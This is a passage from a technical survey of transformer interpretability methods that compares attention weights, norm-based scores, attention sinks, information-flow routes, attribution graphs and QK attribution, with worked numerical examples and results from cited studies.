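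BERT also took less from common words. Rarer words tended to have longer content vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06), so an analysis of the weights alone would miss this pattern.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation model to test whether attention weights or vector lengths better matched words with their translations. For each English word, they took the German word with the largest score and compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths.

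### Attention sinks

The separators in BERT are an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of attention regardless of their relevance. In most language models, the main sink is the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that this token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

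Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to save memory on long texts by letting a model attend only to the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced this to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of the first tokens hardly mattered.

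Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. Because the weights must sum to one, a head that finds no relevant token still has to attend to something. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for a task in which the model must average the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger and output zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must put nearly all its attention on the first token at almost every non-trigger position. If the weights don't have to sum to one, a model can do the task without a sink.

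For a sink to work this way, its content must be small. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is the shortest in their example and the apostrophe's is the longest. So this head writes a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise, although its weights sum to one in both cases.

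A model can depend on an attention sink that contributes little to a head's output. The first token's norm-based score may be close to zero, yet Llama-2-13B fails when the opening tokens are removed. Without them, the softmax shifts their weight to other positions, whose contents then enter the output. The score measures how much a position contributes to a head's output, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing that position.

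In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images, only one of which was nearly empty. In one group of heads, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting it to zero changed little. In the other group, the value vector had an ordinary length, so the head added nearly the same vector at every position, and setting it to zero substantially changed the model's final representations. The two kinds look alike in attention maps and can be distinguished only by examining the value vectors and intervening on them.

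### What a length leaves out

A length shows how much a head adds from a position but not in which direction. The direct effect on the choice between two answers also depends on the angle between the content and the direction that separates them. If $u$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John", and $\theta_j$ is the angle between $u$ and $c_j$, then position $j$ contributes

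$$A_{ij}\,c_j \cdot u = A_{ij}\,\|c_j\|\,\|u\|\cos\theta_j$$

before the final normalisation. The norm-based score keeps $A_{ij}\|c_j\|$ and drops the cosine. Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.5 each, and both contents have length 4. Each position scores 2. If one content points towards "Mary" and the other directly towards "John", they cancel and the head adds nothing. If both point towards "Mary", the head adds a vector of length 4 in her favour. The weights and the lengths are the same in both cases.

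A very short vector has little direct effect on any answer, since a cosine can't exceed 1, but a long one may have a large effect or none. We can therefore use the norm more reliably to rule positions out than to show that they matter.

A long vector may also carry no information about the input. Fesser and colleagues replaced the value of each non-empty sink with the value from another image, and the replacement had much less effect than inserting the value of an ordinary position. The heads they tested seemed to add roughly the same vector for every image. The model depended on that vector, but the vector could not have carried much information about the particular image.

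### Checking weights against interventions

Even with these omissions, weights might point to the routes that matter. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, tested this on induction and on the "Mary and John" task. They ran a model once, treated every attention weight as an edge between two positions, and scored each edge by multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector. Starting from the answer position, they kept the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, then repeated this for the positions those edges came from, for four steps in all. They left out edges to the first token because it is a sink. To check the graph, they set its attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to ten random sets of edges, each the same size as the graph.

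In GPT-2 small, over 100 prompts per task, breaking the selected edges lowered the correct token's logit by 4.42 on the induction task, compared with 0.09 for random edges. On the name task, it lowered the logit difference by 5.30, compared with 0.13. The results were weaker in GPT-2 Medium, where breaking the selected edges did no more damage than breaking random ones on 19 of 100 induction prompts. Finding the graph takes one run of the model, while patching every head of GPT-2 small takes 145.

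Part of the gap arises simply because, as Manvi and Tajreen point out, the selected edges carry far more attention than random ones, so breaking them disturbs the model more wherever they lead. Their experiments did not include a control that matched total attention. Breaking an edge also removes its attention weight and the content it carries together, so the test can identify a route worth studying but not what that content was.

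Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, examined a design in which weights did not match effects. In a model with block attention residuals, each attention or MLP sublayer receives a weighted average of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, instead of their plain sum. Like attention weights, these weights multiply vectors, but they select among depths rather than token positions. Javadov gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with this design 200 prompts that required looking up a value in a short list. He removed one source at a time, rescaled the other weights, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

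| Source | Average weight, attention | Fall when removed | Average weight, MLP | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP sublayers, the embedding received well under half as much weight as the current block, but removing it had about five times the effect. The latest completed block received almost a tenth of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect. Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same architecture with a fixed weighting rule. Its routing weights, including 0.84 on the current block, were the same for every input and so contained nothing the model had learned. He concludes that researchers can use weights to identify candidate pathways but must then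 test them with interventions. The evidence comes from one trained model on one artificial task, and a source whose removal has no effect may still carry information that other sources duplicate.

A third comparison is between how concentrated a head's attention is and the effect of ablating that head. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. They measured concentration by normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the attention falls on one position and 1 when it is spread evenly. On a task where the answer was $a \times b + c$, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had an entropy of 0.22. Ablating head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, but ablating head 0 had almost none. The pattern was similar on a second artificial dataset.

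This shows that a head can attend selectively without being necessary, but not that two heads with the same routing can differ in importance. Entropy doesn't measure which positions a head attends to, and Gupta and colleagues did not check this, so the two heads may have attended to different columns.

### What attention weights are good for

An ordinary run of the model already produces the attention weights, and they record exactly where a head read, whereas saliency scores are estimates that depend on the method. The weights are enough to answer some questions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveys all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B over 102,400 queries, counting attention to sinks separately as abstention. It finds that nearly half of the heads mainly read distant content and most of the others read nearby tokens. This finding is about routing, so measuring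 content would not make it more accurate.

A weight of zero also proves that the head took nothing from that position. The model may still have obtained the information through another head or from a later position that had already copied it.

Attention weights can also be good predictors. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent models helped a separate network classify texts, and Manvi and Tajreen found that raw weights selected edges almost as well as their combined score. Some researchers have used features of attention patterns to predict deception. But weights can predict an outcome by varying with it, without causing it.

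Attention weights explain most when a researcher already knows what a head does with the positions it reads. A name mover head copies the name it attends to, so if its weight shifts from "Mary" to "John", a researcher can predict that it will promote "John". If nobody has examined a head's OV circuit, the same shift shows only that the head read a different word. The head may have raised the logit of "John", lowered it or left it unchanged.

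## Tracing information flow with attention patterns held fixed

Several methods trace the vectors themselves back from a prediction to the input, which recovers information that attention weights omit. To keep the calculation manageable, they hold the attention pattern fixed at its values from an ordinary run. Information-flow routes measure how much each position contributed, and attribution graphs also label what it contributed.

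### Information-flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents one run of a model as a graph. Each node is the residual stream vector at one token position after a given attention layer or MLP. Each edge is an operation that feeds a later node. A node after an attention layer has an incoming edge from every position up to and including its own, and the edge from its own position also includes the existing residual vector. A node after an MLP has two incoming edges, one for the MLP's output and one for the existing vector.

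The next step splits the output of each attention layer into one vector per head and source position. In the notation used earlier, with $h$ for the head, the vector after the attention layer is

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, c^h_j$$

plus constant bias terms. The content $c^h_j$ here includes layer normalisation, with its scale held fixed. Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as "prediction-specific constants". The split is exact for the run in question, but it gives no information about what the weights would have been if some $x_j$ had been different.

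Each vector then gets a score for its share of the sum. The scoring rule comes from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

$$\text{proximity}(z_k, y) = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_k\|_1\big)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_k, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_k, y)}{\sum_n \text{proximity}(z_n, y)}$$

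where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Proximity is how much closer $z_k$ is to the sum than the zero vector is. Suppose $y = (3, 1)$ is made of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The zero vector is at distance 4 from $y$. The vector $(3, 0)$ is at distance 1, so its proximity is 3, and $(0, 1)$ is at distance 3, so its proximity is 1. Their importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

Scoring by length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, would give the same shares in this case. The two rules differ when vectors partly cancel. Suppose the same $y$ is made of $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -2)$. Scoring by length gives $(0, 3)$ as much importance as $(3, 0)$. But both $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -2)$ are further from $y$ than zero is, so ALTI gives them no importance and gives $(3, 0)$ all of it. ALTI therefore takes direction into account, but it ignores the $(0, 1)$ that the cancelling pair adds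 to $y$, and it gives a vector that directly opposes the sum a score of zero instead of a negative one. The ALTI paper uses absolute values instead of squares because a few entries of the residual stream are often disproportionately large, and squaring would let them dominate.

Finally, the algorithm searches from the top down, starting at the last position's final vector. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats. In the two-vector example, a threshold of 0.3 would keep the edge for $(3, 0)$ and drop the other. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04 because a real node has hundreds of incoming vectors. Since the search starts from a whole vector rather than one token's logit, it finds the same routes whichever candidate answer a researcher is studying.

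### The comparison with patching

When Ferrando and Voita proposed information-flow routes, most researchers found the components behind a behaviour by activation patching, which needs a pair of contrasting prompts and a new run of the model for each intervention. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates these experiments. On 50 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind in GPT-2 small, ACDC took 8 minutes and information-flow routes took about 5 seconds, because routes need only one ordinary run per prompt. The outputs are not equivalent, since ACDC tests causal effects and routes describe how vectors add up. ACDC's results also depended heavily on its settings, and it tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

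The routes for these sentences included the heads that patching had found and several that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting each head's activity on sentences with three unrelated names removed the extra heads. Ferrando and Voita concluded that routes show everything used in a prediction, including general-purpose heads, while patching shows only what differs between the two prompts.

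Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used both methods and also noticed that routes give larger circuits with more generic components. They recorded how often each head of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, appeared in the routes for English and Chinese versions of the name task. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. The correlation was still 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated English task about verb tenses, so much of a head's activity may have little to do with the task. Routes were useful to them because Chinese verbs have no past-tense form, so they had no natural pair of prompts to patch.

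A dispute over another task shows what a comparison of routes can miss. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which the model favours numbers above 32. To find the components responsible, they patched in activations from sentences whose start year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita computed routes for both kinds of sentence and found the same heads active, which they argued was to be expected, since choosing a number above 01 also requires a comparison. When the start year ended in "00" instead, the heads became less important, and they took this difference as a sign that patching results are fragile.

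Hanna and colleagues meant "01" to change the year being compared, not to switch the comparison off. A patched component would then favour any year above 01, and the model would make mistakes. Normally, GPT-2 small gave valid years 82 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. When they fed the "01" input to the components they had identified and the ordinary input to everything else, the model gave invalid years 37 points more probability than valid ones.

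The two results are compatible. These heads attend to the last two digits of the start year and copy them to the final position. With "01", the route from that position apparently stays about as strong as before, but the heads copy a different number along it, and only patching detects this change. The "00" test is harder to interpret because GPT-2's tokeniser makes "1700" a single token, which is why Hanna and colleagues excluded such years. Unless Ferrando and Voita split it artificially, the heads had no separate two-digit token to read, and this alone could have weakened the route.

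### What the strength of a route leaves out

Two routes can have equal strength but carry content with opposite effects. Suppose a model receives the prompts "The guard left the gate open. Can I walk through?" and "The guard left the gate shut. Can I walk through?", and a head at the final position attends to the differing word with weight 0.6 in both. Suppose also that a positive first entry in the residual vector favours "yes" and a negative one favours "no". Let the content be $(5, 0)$ for "open" and $(-5, 0)$ for "shut", and let the vector already at the final position be $(0, 1)$.

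For "open", the head writes $0.6 \times (5, 0) = (3, 0)$, and the sum is $(3, 1)$. For "shut", it writes $(-3, 0)$, and the sum is $(-3, 1)$. The distances are the same, so the route from the differing word has an importance of 0.75 in both cases. The two graphs are identical, although one head output favours "yes" and the other favours "no".

Like any measure of a head's output, the importance also combines attention weight and content. Even when a route becomes stronger because the attention weight rose, the graph doesn't show why the weight rose, because it omits queries and keys.

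Ferrando and Voita analyzed what heads write separately. In Llama 2-7B, they found heads that were important for code or non-English text but not for general English. They broke the OV matrices of some of these heads into independent directions and listed the tokens each direction promotes. One direction in a code head promoted "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone". These lists suggest what a head can write, but they don't show what it wrote on a particular prompt.

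Routes are still a fairly good way to rank input tokens by importance. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ranking methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, deleting tokens in order of rank and measuring how quickly the model's original response became less likely. Routes did better than four of the other methods on every task, but worse than the paper's own method on 11 of the 13.

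Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence* that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, routes capture direct contributions from the input to the answer but miss evidence that passes through the written reasoning. In one of their examples, the model had to use an officer's cap in a photograph. Ranking the 176 image patches by direct contribution put the cap 164th, while adding up all the paths through intermediate tokens put it 2nd.

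### Naming the content

To describe what information a head carries, researchers first have to break a long vector into recognisable parts called features. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream that ideally stands for one concept. MLPs make features hard to follow through a model because a feature usually involves many neurons, each of which responds to many unrelated things.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by substituting a transcoder for each MLP. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input while using only a few features at a time:

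$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, determines what it responds to, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers label a feature by looking at what activates it. The tokens that most strongly activated one feature in GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond to surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison of 50 randomly chosen features in a larger model, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41.

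Suppose feature $s$ is active at position $j$ with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and feature $t$ at position $i$ has encoder vector $g_t$. The contribution of $s$ to $t$ through one head is

$$a_s\, A_{ij}\,\big(g_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s\big)$$

The activation and the attention weight depend on the prompt. The part in brackets depends only on trained weights, so it shows which features the head can connect on any prompt.

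This supplies the information about content that routes lacked on the greater-than task. Dunefsky and colleagues took the features in a late MLP that varied most with the start year and traced their inputs back through one attention head. The strongest inputs came from early features that respond to two-digit numbers. The head therefore not only reads from the start year but also passes on information about which number is there.

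*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and to a smaller 18-layer model. Each feature in its cross-layer transcoders reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the active features, the input tokens and the likely output tokens, plus error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the contribution described above, summed over every path through attention heads and the residual stream.

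For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the initials of those words in the right places, and these feed the output "DAG". Information-flow routes could show that the prediction drew on the three words, but the attribution graph also shows that the model used their initials.

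### Why attention is frozen, and at what cost

Contributions add up only while the attention weights are fixed, which is the reason for freezing them both here and in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment with recorded patterns. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, the attention weight is 0.5 and the term in brackets is 0.3. The edge is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. With the weight fixed, doubling the activation doubles the edge to 1.2. In the full model, the stronger key might also raise the weight to 0.8, making the edge 8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.92.

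When attention patterns and normalisation scales are frozen, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same property to extract a circuit with one forward and one backward pass through GPT-2 small. Additivity also gives a principled way to discard the unimportant parts of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed about nine-tenths of the nodes and lost only 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

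They checked their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence and measured effect between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72. But they held attention patterns at their original values in these experiments too. The agreement is evidence that the graphs correctly describe how content moves, and it doesn't show whether the same changes would have redirected attention.

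Ameisen and colleagues state that their graphs capture OV circuits and ignore QK circuits. A feature that affects only where a head attends gets no edge through that head, however much the answer depends on that feature. In the graph for the acronym prompt, "National" has almost no influence, and they suspect this is because it mainly affects attention patterns.

Sometimes the omitted part is the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter "B" next to 1945, but didn't show why the model chose that option. The graph had the same gap for a prompt in which the model recalled the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like these. They chose their main case studies to avoid the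 problem, so the success of those studies is not evidence that the problem is rare.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, also points out that the original graphs don't show which heads carried the information, because each edge sums over heads. Separating them is difficult because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Part of the paper's solution is QK attribution, which explains attention scores by pairs of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs in the retrained model than in the original.

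Some of the gaps that Ameisen and colleagues list concern content. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their suppression matters. Replacing all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoders preserved its top prediction on only half of a varied set of prompts. Each graph includes corrections that make it match the original output on its own prompt, but the original model may still have produced that output in a different way.

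| | Information-flow routes | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Source position | Yes, for each head | Yes, but summed over heads |
| Named content | No, only its share of the sum | Yes, as features, apart from error nodes |
| Reason for the routing | No, weights are fixed | No, weights are fixed |

Freezing attention patterns was still common in 2026. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its graphs with a software library that treats attention as constant. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves the causes of attention patterns to future work.

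Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, avoids freezing attention by comparing a run on the original prompt with a run in which an end-of-text token replaces each context token under study. At each attention layer, it divides the change in output between weights and values using the equal split described earlier. It then follows the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for redirecting attention even if no head copies anything from it. But each input token's final score adds its effects through weights to its effects through values, so a high score can mean that the token supplied content, attracted attention, sent attention elsewhere, or did some combination of these.

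## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why a head attended to one position and not another. To explain that, researchers have to trace the query and the key back to whatever produced them, and they have developed several ways to do this since 2024. They have also found heads that seem to convey information entirely through which position they attend to. These heads are hard cases for the distinction between routing and content.

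### Expanding a score into feature pairs

QK attribution, the method of Kamath and colleagues, relies on the attention score being bilinear, meaning that the score is linear in each residual vector when the other is held fixed. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of parts, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ expands into four products.

The parts come from sparse autoencoders. Unlike a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the same vector it receives, again using only a few active features. At position $i$ this gives

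$$x_i = b + \sum_m a_m^{i}\, d_m + r_i$$

where $b$ is a constant bias, $a_m^i$ is the activation of feature $m$ at position $i$, $d_m$ is the direction of that feature, and $r_i$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_m\sum_n a_m^i\, a_n^j\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n + \sum_m a_m^i\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_n a_n^j\; b^\top W_{QK}\, d_n + b^\top W_{QK}\, b\Big) + \text{error terms}$$

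Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the receiving position with a feature at the source. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which writes out the same expansion without the error terms, expresses each of these terms as the product of the two activations, which depend on the prompt, and a factor that depends only on trained weights. The third sum is what the source features contribute to the score regardless of what the query contains. The second sum and the last term don't depend on $j$, so they add the same amount to every position's score and have no effect on the attention weights after the softmax.

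Suppose a feature for "an aunt's name comes next" has activation 2 at the receiving position, a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has activation 3 at "Sally", and the weight-only factor, including the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the query-side bias adds 1 because "Sally" is a name, the score is 4. If the only other position has a score of 2, "Sally" gets an attention weight of 0.88. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature, its score would be 1 and its attention weight 0.27.

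### Finding the heads that matter

A list of feature pairs is useful only for heads that affected the answer. Kamath and colleagues find these by calculating how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. For an edge from feature $m$ at position $j$ to feature $n$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = a_m^j\, a_n^i\, \big(d_n^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_m\big)\, A_{ij}^h$$

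A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source and its OV circuit maps the source feature to a vector that points towards the target feature. The loading therefore combines routing and content, and QK attribution explains the routing factor, $A_{ij}^h$.

This formula works only between adjacent layers. In a graph built from transcoders, two connected features may be many layers apart. At each layer in between, information can stay where it is or pass through any of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow $13^5$ combinations, about 371,000, before counting the positions that each path could visit. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues decompose the residual stream into features at every layer, a method they call checkpointing. Each path between features in adjacent layers then passes through at most one head.

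They also tried decomposing only the outputs of attention layers, and replacing those layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features each move between positions through a learned mixture of heads. Both left larger reconstruction errors than the method they chose. But with that method, attributions through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe one prompt and generalise poorly to others.

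### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Sally" after the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the word.

The loadings point to a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". According to their QK attributions, these heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

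The edit didn't change those heads' values, so they could still have copied the word "Sally". The model lost the answer because the heads no longer attended to that word. The edit had to cover many heads because others compensated for the loss. When the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen, editing fewer than half as many was enough.

Another set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. These heads attend from "Sally" to the word before it. Their scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query matching "title preceding name" features in the key, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads then write "the last token was Aunt" at "Sally". The two steps are those of an induction head, except that the second step matches a category as well as a particular word. Kamath and colleagues did not examine how position affects the match, though it would presumably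 matter in a text that mentions two aunts.

A single pair of features rarely accounts for a whole attention score. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" match features for "token after 'Mary'", and the aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions also match. Each match draws attention to "Sue", so naming only one as the reason would be wrong.

In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that fetch "B" respond to "correct answer" features at the tokens of the option "1945". Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. The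 model's answer changed as they varied the strength of the edit, which they took as confirmation.

### What QK attribution leaves unexplained

The multiple-choice case also shows that the explanation can be incomplete. The heads read option B because the model had marked it as correct, but this doesn't explain how the model identified it as correct. The graph suggests that features for "1945" and for "end of World War II" both contributed, but error nodes hide the inputs coming from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further.

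A second gap is that QK attribution explains a position's score but not its weight, which also depends on the scores of other positions because of the softmax. If the other position in the invented example scored 6 instead of 2, the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.88 to 0.12, but the list of feature pairs for "Sally" would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to identify which ones kept a head from attending to another position.

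### Signals in the query–key matrix

One alternative takes its directions from the head's own weights and needs no trained autoencoder. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, so that the score (before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each piece compares one direction $u_k$ at the receiving position with one direction $v_k$ at the source, and $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 pieces. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few pieces usually account for the score on the "Mary and John" task. They discarded the largest set of pieces whose contributions to the score summed to zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer remained, and often only two or three. They then searched for the earlier heads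 that had written along the remaining directions.

To account for competition between positions, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) replaces the score with "relative attention", a position's score minus the average score of the others. Relative attention is still linear, so it can be divided among components, but it is only a rough substitute for the softmax. A position with a score of 4 has a relative attention of 2 whether the other three score 2, 2 and 2 or 6, 0 and 0, but its attention weight is 0.71 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

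Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the real attention weight instead. Their method, ACC++, starts with a set of candidate signals, each of which is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one singular direction. It estimates how much each candidate raises the weight, then removes candidates in order of that estimate until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. Tracing back through the model this way, they obtained much smaller graphs than with the earlier method. On the name task, the average graph shrank from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

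They also found that one head can attend for different reasons on different prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word is "Kelly", the second name. Four earlier heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which causes a name mover head to attend to that name. When the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, the same name mover head responds to more general signals about repeated structure. A heatmap would show it attending to the correct name in both cases.

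The labels are less well supported than the signals. Another language model wrote them, and a statistical test checked whether each label fit its signal's strongest examples better than it fit random text. Labels for 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also does not trace signals back through MLPs, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it.

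A researcher who already has a hypothesis can test it more directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of items in lettered boxes and asked which box held a particular item, such as jam. They compared queries and keys for boxes that matched the question in one respect with those for boxes that did not, which isolated the directions responsible for the match. Some directions encoded the item's place in the list and others its identity. Swapping both the order and identity parts of the keys between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other, while swapping either part alone moved less. The method divides each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder that the hypothesis doesn't explain, but it can't identify features that researchers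 haven't thought to test for.

### Parameter subcomponents and programs

All of these methods analyse one head at a time, but a single attention behaviour may be spread over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the weight matrices into simple pieces called parameter subcomponents. They train the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any given input. The unnecessary ones must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Each attention score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, and a pair can act in several heads at once.

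In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, one such pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention in every head in the layer that had attended strongly to recent tokens. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". The match is crude, and the verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Someone reading only the attention pattern might mistake this for a meaningful connection.

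Sometimes explaining the routing adds little. When this model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", one of the two main pathways carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position. The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so they generally route information from the previous word. The answer is "her" because of the content this pathway carries, and removing one of its output subcomponents changed the model's top prediction to "his". This account is incomplete. The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents, and adversarially removing subcomponents outside it lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

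In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a Python program that reproduces the pattern using only the text, not the model's internals. They scored the match by overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position divided by the sum of the larger. If a head's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

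They then put the programs' patterns into the models and left the values to be computed as usual. Replacing a quarter of the heads in this way raised perplexity by as little as 16%. But they replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those may be attention sinks that hardly affect the model's performance. For up to about a quarter of the heads in TinyLlama-1.1B, setting the same heads to zero did no more harm than using the programs' patterns.

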